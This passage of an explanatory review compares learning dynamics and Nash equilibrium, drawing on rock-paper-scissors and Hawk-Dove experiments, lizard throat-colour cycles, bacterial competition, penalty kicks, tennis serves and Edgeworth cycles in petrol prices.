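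This outcome was very unequal. When the groups fully separate, one earns 15 per player and the other earns 3, so half the students had good reason to resist, but most of them gave in. Early in each period, both groups played Hawk more often than the dynamics predict. Oprea and colleagues suspect that short-lived vendettas caused this.

The software also gave every student a random strategy at the start of each period. When this put one group above two thirds Hawks and the other below, any such dynamic predicts that the first group will become the Hawks. This prediction was right about 90% of the time when that group had also been the Hawks in the previous period, but only about half the time when the other group had been. Players' choices evidently depended on their memory of earlier periods, which these dynamics leave out.

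### A test of the long-run average

Hawk-Dove has at least one stable equilibrium in each arrangement. In some versions of rock-paper-scissors the only equilibrium is unstable, and the frequencies in fictitious play never settle. In 2009 Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins showed that a prediction is still possible if players give more weight to recent rounds than to distant ones. Play then approaches a fixed loop, called a Shapley polygon, and its average over time converges to the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP), which can be far from the Nash equilibrium.

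Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, used a game in which the two predictions differ sharply, rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy called Dumb. Dumb earns 90 against rock, paper or scissors and 0 against itself, while each of the other three earns 20 against Dumb. In the unstable version, a win pays 120, a tie 90 and a loss 0. In the stable version, a win pays 150 and a tie 60.

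Both versions have one Nash equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time and Rock, Paper and Scissors a sixth of the time each. In the unstable version, learners should instead cycle among Rock, Paper and Scissors and abandon Dumb, so the TASP prediction for Dumb is zero. When most people play Rock, for example, Paper earns close to 120 and Dumb at most 90.

The experiment had 144 students in groups of 12, who met in random pairs for 80 rounds. (A tornado warning ended one session after 70.) Half of the groups received 2.5 times as much money per point, which should make people respond more precisely to payoffs. This is how often they chose Dumb:

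| | Lower pay | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable game** | 42% | 38% |
| **Unstable game** | 37% | 26% |

Nash equilibrium predicts that students will play Dumb 50% of the time in all four cells. They were furthest from this in the unstable game with higher pay, as learning theory predicts. But they still played Dumb 26% of the time there, which is far from zero, and its use rose over time in every treatment. The experiment supports the direction of the TASP prediction but not its size. It also produced no evidence of cycles, although the theory behind the prediction depends on them.

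### Watching a group circle

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) used the continuous method from Hawk-Dove in their next experiment, reported in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*. Groups of eight students played for three minutes at a time, and each student's payoff depended on the average choice of the other players. Students chose a mixture of rock, paper and scissors by clicking inside a triangle on the screen. A heat map coloured the triangle to show what every mixture would earn at that moment.

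The table gives the payoff to the sign on the left, first in the unstable game and then in the stable one.

| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 60 / 36 | 0 / 24 | 66 / 66 |
| **Paper** | 72 / 96 | 60 / 36 | 30 / 30 |
| **Scissors** | 0 / 24 | 72 / 96 | 60 / 36 |

Both games have the same equilibrium, 25% Rock, 25% Paper and 50% Scissors, with an average payoff of 48. In the unstable game, a win earns 6 to 12 more than a tie and a loss earns 30 to 60 less. In the stable game, a win earns 30 to 60 more and a loss 6 to 12 less. A third game swapped Rock and Paper in the unstable game, so any cycle should run in the opposite direction.

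The experiment used four versions of play. In slow play, a student's mixture moved gradually toward the point the student clicked, taking ten seconds to go from one corner of the triangle to another. In instant play, it jumped there. In the two discrete versions, everyone chose simultaneously in each of 20 nine-second rounds. One of these versions allowed any mixture, and the other allowed only a single sign.

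To count cycles, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle, along which Rock has a share of 25% and Paper less than 25%. A group that circles from Rock to Paper to Scissors crosses this line once per turn, each time with Rock's share rising. Their index is the number of these crossings minus the number in the opposite direction, divided by the total. It is 1 if the group always circles from Rock to Paper to Scissors and near 0 if it wanders.

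Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on “Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game”*, found two mistakes in the counting program, which the original researchers confirmed. These are the corrected averages per three-minute period:

| | Forward crossings | Backward crossings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow, unstable** | 8.2 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| **Slow, stable** | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
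| **Instant, unstable** | 31.9 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| **Instant, stable** | 25.2 | 5.5 | 0.65 |
| **Discrete mixtures, unstable** | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| **Discrete mixtures, stable** | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.38 |
| **Discrete single signs, unstable** | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| **Discrete single signs, stable** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.13 |

In slow play of the unstable game, groups completed a cycle about every 22 seconds and never cycled backward. In the reversed game, they completed 8.5 backward cycles and 0.3 forward cycles per period. The two games have the same equilibrium and differ only in which sign beats which, so the reversal is strong evidence that the payoffs drove the cycles.

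Cycles in the stable game were a surprise because in theory they should die out. They shrank over successive periods, but even in the later ones groups stayed about 0.1 away from the equilibrium (with shares measured from 0 to 1). Cason and colleagues suggest that people change their strategy in steps too large to settle, so a group that jumps most of the way to its best response overshoots the equilibrium. In their simulations of such jumps, the stable game never settled exactly, but it always stayed closer to equilibrium than the unstable one.

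The dynamics predict loops of different sizes. Cason and colleagues measured size by adding up the squared differences between the three shares and their equilibrium values, then averaging over the period. Under the replicator equation, a group playing the unstable game should spiral outward to the edges of the triangle. Under the best-response dynamic, it should approach a loop on which Paper reaches 78% and Scissors 89%, with a size of 0.187. The observed loops were smaller, from about 0.04 in slow play to about 0.13 when students chose single signs in rounds. A smoothed best-response dynamic with fairly imprecise players fits them better. For every way of moving, the loops were smaller in the stable game.

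The averages over time were nevertheless close to equilibrium. No sign's average share was more than about nine percentage points from its equilibrium value in any treatment, although statistical tests rejected exact Nash play in all of them. The reversed game gave a sharper test. Nash equilibrium predicts the same averages in both unstable games, while TASP predicts that Rock and Paper will trade places:

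| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium, both games** | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| **TASP, unstable game** | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| **Slow play, unstable game** | 23% | 28% | 49% |
| **TASP, reversed game** | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| **Slow play, reversed game** | 30% | 24% | 46% |

Players also earned more on average in the unstable games (48.8 to 50.7) than the Nash equilibrium payoff of 48, and in most treatments their earnings were closer to the TASP value of 51.1. Cycling raised their earnings because the most common sign ties with itself, and ties pay well in these games.

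### Winning, losing and the next choice

Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, looked for cycles in discrete rounds, without a heat map. At Zhejiang University, 360 students in 60 groups of six played 300 rounds each. In every round a computer paired the members of each group at random, and each student learned only the opponent's choice and their own payoff. A tie paid 1, a loss 0, and a win 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. The equilibrium, in which players choose each action one third of the time, is unstable if a win pays less than 2 and stable if it pays more.

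The students chose Rock 36% of the time, Paper 33% and Scissors 32%, close to equilibrium. To look for cycles, Wang and colleagues plotted the group's choices in each round as a point in a triangle, measured the angle by which the point turned around the centre from one round to the next, and added up the angles. If everyone had chosen at random, forward and backward turns would have cancelled out. Instead, groups moved on average from Rock to Paper to Scissors at every payoff level:

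| Payoff for a win | 1.1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Net turns in 300 rounds** | 9.3 | 8.1 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| **Predicted from students' responses** | 10.5 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

This is one full turn every 32 to 56 rounds. The cycling was slightly faster in the second half of the session than in the first, so it was not dying out, but it was faint. Of the 59 groups in the analysis, 11 had turned slightly backward by the end. The differences between groups were about as large as the average turning, so one or two groups would not have been enough to establish the cycle.

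The second row of the table comes from a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. After a win, students tended to repeat the winning sign. After a loss, if a win paid at least 2, they were most likely to switch to the sign that would have beaten their opponent. For example, a student whose Rock lost to Paper tended to play Scissors next, rather than copy the winner by playing Paper. In this game, both halves of the rule are best responses to the opponent's last choice, since a Rock that has just beaten Scissors is still the best reply to Scissors.

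An example shows why such responses move the group's choices around the cycle. Suppose half of a large population plays Rock, a quarter plays Paper and a quarter plays Scissors. Losers always shift in this way, and everyone else repeats their choice. Scissors players often lose to Rock and switch to Paper, while most Paper players don't lose, so they stay with Paper.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
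|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| **After 1 round** | 44% | 31% | 25% |
| **After 2 rounds** | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| **After 3 rounds** | 34% | 35% | 30% |

Paper is now the most common sign, but the bulge is almost gone. In a population this large, the cycle would fade within a few more rounds, but in a group of six, chance keeps creating new bulges, which all travel the same way. This probably explains why the cycles were both faint and persistent.

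Wang and colleagues measured how often students stayed or shifted after a win, a tie and a loss, and calculated the cycling that would result, without fitting these rates to the observed cycles. A rival model, in which each student's next choice depends only on their own last choice, predicts almost no cycling. The cycle comes from how students respond to each other, so it was not clear in individual students' choices.

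### Distance from equilibrium and speed of turning

Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015), in *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, used the same payoffs with wins worth 1.1, 2 or 4. They ran 30 sessions of 100 rounds with 12 students each, and every student played against all 11 others. They measured distance as the number of students who would have to change their choice to produce four of each sign. For example, 8 Rocks, 3 Papers and 1 Scissors gives a distance of 4.

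If everyone chose each strategy with equal probability, a session's average distance would be about 1.9 and would fall between 1.70 and 2.11 in 95% of sessions. When a win paid 1.1, 9 of the 10 sessions were above this range. When it paid 2 or 4, 19 of the 20 sessions were within the range and the other was below it. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues used only the last 50 rounds, so slow convergence alone does not explain the larger distances in the unstable game.

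In the Chinese experiment, the payoff for a win made no statistically significant difference to the cycling. This is compatible with the result of Hoffman and colleagues, who measured how far groups strayed from equilibrium, because Wang and colleagues measured how fast groups cycled. Cason and colleagues measured both and found that instability made the cycles larger without clearly changing their frequency. The payoffs thus seem to determine mainly the size of a cycle, and a small cycle can persist where the equilibrium is stable.

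Hoffman and colleagues also found signs of cycling. In half of their sessions, students learned their own payoff and the group's average after each round. They were 14 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice that had earned above the average than one that had earned below it. In those sessions, rounds with many Rocks tended to come before rounds with many Papers, which tended to come before rounds with many Scissors. The evidence for cycling was weaker among the other students, who learned how many people had chosen each sign and seemed to switch between ways of anticipating the group.

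### Why earlier experiments found no cycles

Early studies mainly compared average frequencies with equilibrium, which can hide cycling, and their runs were often too short to reveal it. At the pace the Chinese groups cycled, the 16 rounds of Friedman's longest games would cover at most half a cycle, and the 80 rounds of the Dumb experiment about two cycles. An early version of Hoffman and colleagues' study also reported no cycles, according to the 2013 paper by Cason and colleagues. The published version detected them by comparing each round with the one before.

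A more serious objection is that the experimental setup may itself produce the cycles. A heat map shows players at every moment which choice would earn the most, so they hardly need to work out a best response. Slow adjustment also forces the group to move smoothly, as the differential equations assume. In the discrete rounds of the unstable game, which had the heat map, groups completed one net cycle about every 9 to 12 rounds, at least three times as fast as the students in China. The payoffs, group sizes and matching also differed, so the heat map may explain only part of the difference in speed.

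The heat map is not essential for cycles, though, since the students in China had none. They were randomly paired and saw only one opponent's choice per round, which Zhou (2016) points out in *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* is closer to decisions under uncertainty than a contest against everyone at once. Nor is the heat map enough on its own to produce clear cycles. In discrete play of the stable game, the cycle index was not reliably different from zero even with the heat map on the screen.

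Wang, Zhu and Xu dispute this last result. They moved the end of the tripwire from the equilibrium to 23% Rock and 26% Paper in one discrete treatment, and to 22% Rock and 40% Paper in the other. The index was then significantly above zero in both. They say the new points are close to the groups' averages, around which the cycles turn. But in the second treatment the average was 25% Rock and 32% Paper, and its index was only 0.14. Moving the tripwire after seeing the data also makes it easier to find a cycle by chance. The larger Chinese experiment, with its 59 groups and a fixed centre, is better evidence that cycles occur in discrete play.

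In 2013 Seth Frey and Robert Goldstone also reported cycles in a game similar to rock-paper-scissors but with more than three actions. They attributed the cycles to players' reasoning about each other's reasoning, so learning from past payoffs is not the only possible cause.

Later work has returned to players' average earnings while they keep moving. *On the Empirical Relevance of Correlated Equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2022) studied a game that resembles rock-paper-scissors or matching pennies. Without a mediator, average play came close to a correlated equilibrium that pays more than the game's only Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, which has the same structure as Hawk-Dove, some treatments ended near an unequal pure equilibrium, as in the two-group experiment. In others, players colluded, which simple learning rules do not predict.

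## Evidence from animals, microbes and professional sport

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to estimate payoffs from behaviour instead of setting them. They have found both cycles and play close to equilibrium. The best-known cycle occurs in a small lizard in California.

### Three kinds of lizard

Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats in the breeding season, and males of each colour tend to get mates in a different way. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with several females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their females closely. Yellow males hold no territory and look like females, which helps them sneak onto other males' land to mate. Orange males take females from blue males, yellow males get past orange males that have too many females to watch, and blue males keep yellow males out.

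Sinervo and Lively (1996), in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, followed the lizards on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop from 1990 to 1995. They marked every adult and mapped home ranges from more than 9,000 sightings. They estimated a male's fitness by counting the females on his range, with partial credit for any he shared. Each blue neighbour added about 1.1 females to the number an orange male had to himself in 1993, and each yellow neighbour reduced an orange male's count by about half a female in 1995. Blue was most common in 1991, orange in 1992, and yellow in 1993 and 1994. By 1995 blue was common again.

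Six years of data covered only about one cycle, which could have been due to chance or weather. Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, used counts up to 2013 and added three more outcrops, which they had stocked in 1999 with lizards bred so that a different colour gene was most common on each. The populations cycled every four to five years, and within ten generations all four were roughly in step.

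Friedman and colleagues then estimated the payoffs that made the yearly changes most likely, assuming the lizards followed the replicator equation with separate generations and some chance variation. As expected, yellow was the best reply to orange, blue to yellow and orange to blue. But each colour did worst against its own kind, as if losing at rock-paper-scissors gave a higher payoff than tying. Such payoffs make a population spiral quickly inward to a stable mix. If the payoffs stayed constant, the lizards would settle within five to eight years at about 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow, measured as shares of the colour genes.

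On this account, the mix of lizard colours keeps changing because the equilibrium does. Hot summers and crowding change the payoffs from year to year, and in many years the equilibrium excludes one of the colours. Shared weather would also explain why the four outcrops became synchronised. The most famous biological example of a cycle may therefore be a population following a stable equilibrium whose position keeps changing. The estimates cannot test the replicator equation, though, because Friedman and colleagues assumed it to calculate them.

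They also wrongly assumed that each colour has its own version of a gene. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, compared the DNA of 44 orange and 45 blue males and found one region that separated them. All the orange males had two copies of an "orange" version, and 42 of the blue males had at least one copy of a "blue" version. Yellow males had no version of their own, and 16 of the 20 tested carried the blue one.

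Corl and colleagues propose that a male with the blue version turns blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he doesn't. Field workers had already seen yellow males turn blue late in the season, usually when a territory became free. According to The New York Times (2026), other researchers had long argued that males take their colour from cues in their surroundings, so each side of that dispute was partly right.

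The discovery also makes the cycle harder to interpret. In 14 years of surveys, the shares of blue and yellow males tended to rise and fall together, and both fell when orange rose. This looks more like orange competing with the other two than like three types becoming common in turn. Some simulations of the new genetics cycle, and others reach a steady state. One of the cycling simulations completes a cycle in six generations, close to the five years seen in the field, while a model with three inherited colours takes 44 generations.

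The new model also better explains how the colours survive together. In a simulated population of 100 where all three types were inherited, one of the gene versions disappeared within 1,000 generations in 91% of runs. When 40% of the males with the blue version became yellow, this happened in only 3% of runs. The replicator equation assumes that offspring copy their parent's strategy, but the three colours seem to survive together here because some males do not.

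Biologists have looked for similar games in other lizards with mixed success. The European wall lizard also has several throat colours, but *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* did not find that the colour types differed in their social and sexual behaviour or use of space. In some populations of that species, a new aggressive type is now eliminating colours that had coexisted for millions of years. Lund University's *Hulk lizard knocks out ancient colour palette* reports that the yellow and orange types disappeared and only white remained.

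### Bacteria on a plate and in a flask

Bacteria copy themselves, so they fit the replicator equation better than lizards do. In 2002 Benjamin Kerr, Margaret Riley and two co-authors tested a rock-paper-scissors game with three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One strain makes a toxin called a colicin, which a few of its cells release by bursting. A second is sensitive to the toxin. The third is resistant because a mutation altered the proteins through which the toxin enters.

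The toxin makers kill the sensitive cells. The sensitive cells outgrow the resistant ones, because the altered proteins also take up nutrients. The resistant cells outgrow the toxin makers, because making the toxin slows their growth. Kerr and his co-authors measured the last two relationships directly. Over a day in liquid, the resistant strain doubled 59% as many times as the sensitive strain and 1.9 times as many as the toxin maker.

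They grew the three strains together for a week, about 66 generations, in three ways:

- In shaken flasks, they moved a small sample to fresh liquid every day.
- On still plates, they pressed each day's growth onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the velvet, which kept every patch of bacteria in its place.
- On mixed plates, they did the same but pressed the old plate down several times at different angles, which scrambled the patches.

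All three strains stayed common on the still plates. In the flasks, the sensitive strain vanished within about a day and the toxin-producing strain within about five, leaving only the resistant strain. The mixed plates gave almost the same result as the flasks, so the mixing caused the losses, not the liquid.

In a flask, the toxin reaches and kills every sensitive cell. With no sensitive cells left to hold it back, the resistant strain then outgrows the toxin makers. On a still plate, the killing happens only where patches meet. Photographs show toxin makers advancing into sensitive patches while resistant cells advance into the toxin makers' patches, so no strain can be beaten everywhere at once. The review *Spatial structure* adds that a rare toxin maker gains little in a mixed population, because its competitors share the space it clears, whereas on a surface it can take that space itself.

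The population in the flask ends at a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium, because a single sensitive cell would outgrow its resistant neighbours, just as a single Hawk would prosper among Doves. It stays there because no sensitive cells are left. A static analysis would not predict this outcome, but a dynamic model that allows for extinction does. The experiment could not show how long the strains would coexist on a surface, because it ended after a week, when new resistant mutants had begun to arise from the sensitive strain.

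In 2004 Benjamin Kirkup and Riley tested the game in living mice. They put three mice in each of 12 cages, gave each mouse in a cage a different strain, and sampled their droppings twice a week for 12 weeks. A single strain nearly always dominated a mouse's gut, but the dominant strain changed about a hundred times in all. Statistical tests supported each of the three expected replacements.

Diversity still declined. The toxin maker had disappeared from all but two cages by the seventh week, and some cages ended up with only the resistant strain. With a second type of toxin, the sensitive strain died out too early to show whether it could displace the resistant one. Kirkup and Riley then put a mouse carrying the sensitive strain into each cage that the resistant strain had taken over. The sensitive strain displaced the resistant one in 11 of 16 mice, a result just short of conventional statistical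 significance. They argue that each mouse acts as one patch, so a cage has only three patches, while wild mice live in groups of 5 to 100. The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* reported that some researchers remained unconvinced.

### Penalty kicks

Professional sport provides the best field evidence for equilibrium. In a football penalty, the ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the same moment as the kicker. The two players have opposing interests, and the outcome is a goal or no goal.

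Ignacio Palacios-Huerta published an analysis of more than 1,400 professional penalties in 2003. A right-footed player's natural side is the left, where it is easier to shoot hard, and a left-footed player's is the right. These are the percentages of penalties that ended in a goal:

| | Keeper covers the other side | Keeper covers the natural side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots to the other side** | 58.3 | 95.0 |
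| **Kicker shoots to the natural side** | 92.9 | 69.9 |

In the equilibrium of this game, the kicker shoots to the natural side 61.5% of the time and the keeper covers it 58.0% of the time. The actual figures were 60.0% and 57.7%.

Economists have two tests for equilibrium play, and neither requires knowing the payoff table. The first is whether each action succeeds equally often. In a penalty kick, if the keeper covers the kicker's natural side 58.0% of the time, the kicker scores 79.6% of the time on either side. If one side had a higher success rate, the kicker should use it more, and the keeper should then cover it more.

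The second test is whether a player's choices follow a pattern over time, which an opponent could exploit. A common method is to count runs, or unbroken stretches of the same choice. Ten kicks that alternate between left and right have ten runs, while five to the left followed by five to the right have two. A player who tossed a fair coin would average 5.5 runs over ten kicks. Palacios-Huerta found that the players he studied passed both tests.

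In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose studied 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues, and their results were also consistent with equilibrium. They treated the middle of the goal as a third option and worked out which predictions hold when researchers combine data on players with different abilities.

Combining data from different opponents can make equilibrium play look like a mistake. Suppose a kicker takes 100 penalties against each of two keepers. Against the weaker one, the kicker scores 90% of the time on both sides and shoots left 80% of the time. Against the stronger one, the kicker scores 70% of the time on both sides and shoots left 20% of the time. The success rates on the two sides are equal against each keeper, as the theory predicts, but the combined data show an 86% success rate on the left and 74% on the right. *Heterogeneity in Mixed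 Strategy Equilibrium* avoids this problem by studying players who faced the same opponents repeatedly. Most of them behaved as the theory predicts, and treating their opponents as identical led to false rejections of the theory.

### Tennis serves

A tennis server also has to be unpredictable. In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders analysed ten matches between top male players. They made 40 comparisons of how often a player won the point after serving to the receiver's left or right, treating the two halves of the court separately. The differences were no larger than chance would produce. However, the players switched sides too often for their serves to be random.

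The first result is weaker than it looks. If a player served 40 times to each side and truly won 70% of the points on one and 60% on the other, the usual test would detect the difference only about one time in six. *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?* makes the same criticism, using a broader set of matches that includes women and juniors. Its players also passed Walker and Wooders's tests, but a simple rule based on earlier serves might explain many players' choices.

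Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, answered the objection about sample size with nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches, recorded by a ball-tracking system. Win rates were very close to the theory's predictions for men and somewhat less close for women, and they were closer for higher-ranked players than for lower-ranked ones. Gauriot and colleagues also showed that the older statistical tests are not valid for samples this large and replaced them with one that better detects mistakes by the receiver.

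Equal win rates on each point do not prove that a player is serving as well as possible. Axel Anderson and three co-authors argued in 2024 that a serve's success depends partly on the previous serves, because players repeat a recent movement more easily. If so, good play can include a pattern over time, and Walker and Wooders's second result may not count against equilibrium. But Anderson and his co-authors also counted serves aimed at the receiver's body, and calculated that most top players could win more of their service games with a different plan.

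Equal win rates also don't rule out learning, since fictitious play would bring average play close to equilibrium in a zero-sum game too. But the men in Walker and Wooders's matches were not using fictitious play, because it would have made them repeat a choice for long stretches, and they switched more often than they would have by choosing at random.

### Petrol prices

In some cities, petrol prices jump within a day or two and then fall gradually until the next jump, usually one or two weeks later. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole gave it a modern explanation in 1988.

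Suppose two stations pay $1.00 a litre for petrol and take turns setting a price in whole cents. Drivers buy 1,000 litres a day from the cheaper station, or half from each if the prices are equal. At $1.10 each station earns $50 a day, but one that cuts its price to $1.09 earns $90. The other then undercuts it, and so on. At $1.01 each earns only $5, and a further cut would earn nothing.

A station that always played a best response to its rival's current price would stop there. But a station that looks ahead can return to $1.10, lose $5 for a day, and let its rival move up to $1.09. It can then charge $1.08 and earn $80. Both stations gain from the jump, but the one that waits gains more, so each would like the other to go first.

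In Maskin and Tirole's model, each firm's plan is a best response to the other's, and these plans make prices rise and fall, so a price cycle can be an equilibrium. Petrol prices are good evidence of strategic cycling, but they do not show that firms fail to reach a Nash equilibrium.

Noel (2007), in *Edgeworth Price Cycles*, recorded prices at Toronto petrol stations every twelve hours. Prices moved in large, fast cycles that were closely synchronised between stations. Noel tested Edgeworth cycle theory's predictions about how firms behave at different points of a cycle, and found that the theory fitted the evidence better than the competing explanations.

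Economists mainly dispute whether cycles are a sign of competition or collusion, a question set for students in the University of Alberta's *Pricing Cycles in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2012). Noel (2007), in *Edgeworth Price Cycles, Cost-Based Pricing, and Sticky Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, found that cycles in Canadian cities were more common where there were more small firms, and faster and taller where there were very many. This supports the competition view, because small firms have the most to gain from undercutting. Other economists have found evidence for collusion: one company often leads price increases in American cities, and stations in Norway raised their prices at the same time each week. Stations could also do both in the same cycle, competing as prices fall and coordinating as they rise.

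Zimmerman, Yun and Taylor, in *Edgeworth Price Cycles in Gasoline*, examined 350 American cities from 1996 to 2007 and found such cycles in only a small number, mostly in the upper Midwest. Maskin and Tirole's model also has equilibria with a constant price, so it cannot by itself explain why prices cycle in some cities but not others.

### Why some cases cycle and others do not

The difference between these cases probably depends more on the speed and form of the response than on opposed interests, since a penalty kick and rock-paper-scissors are both zero-sum. A lizard population mostly responds to this year's mix of colours through the next generation, a year later, when the mix may have changed again. A petrol station can see its rival's price on a sign and respond within hours. A kicker and a keeper choose at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's choice until a later penalty.

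Professionals also have high stakes, years of practice and opponents who look for patterns. Higher-ranked tennis players fit the equilibrium predictions better, which suggests that these conditions matter. This does not show that practice teaches equilibrium play, because players who serve badly are also less likely to reach the top. The experiment that tested footballers in the laboratory might have resolved the question, but Wooders's later analysis cast doubt on its result.

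The length of the record affects what researchers can see. A century of lizard counts would cover only about 20 five-year cycles, while ten years of petrol prices can cover several hundred price cycles. In sport, researchers often combine several seasons, so the averages could look like equilibrium even if goalkeepers slowly came to favour one side, kickers responded and the goalkeepers then changed back.

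Payoffs are the hardest thing to observe. For the lizards, earlier estimates based on the number of offspring a male fathered made a tie better than a loss. Friedman and colleagues based their estimates on sons that survived to adulthood and found that a loss was better than a tie. Both sets of estimates give a cycle of best replies, but the population spirals in slowly under the first and quickly under the second. Researchers who study petrol stations can observe prices more easily than each station's sales and costs, so they can rarely calculate whether a particular price rise was a best response. Goals and points are much clearer payoffs, which is one reason the evidence for equilibrium is strongest in sport. But that evidence comes from players who had already had years to learn, and it contains little information about how they reached equilibrium.
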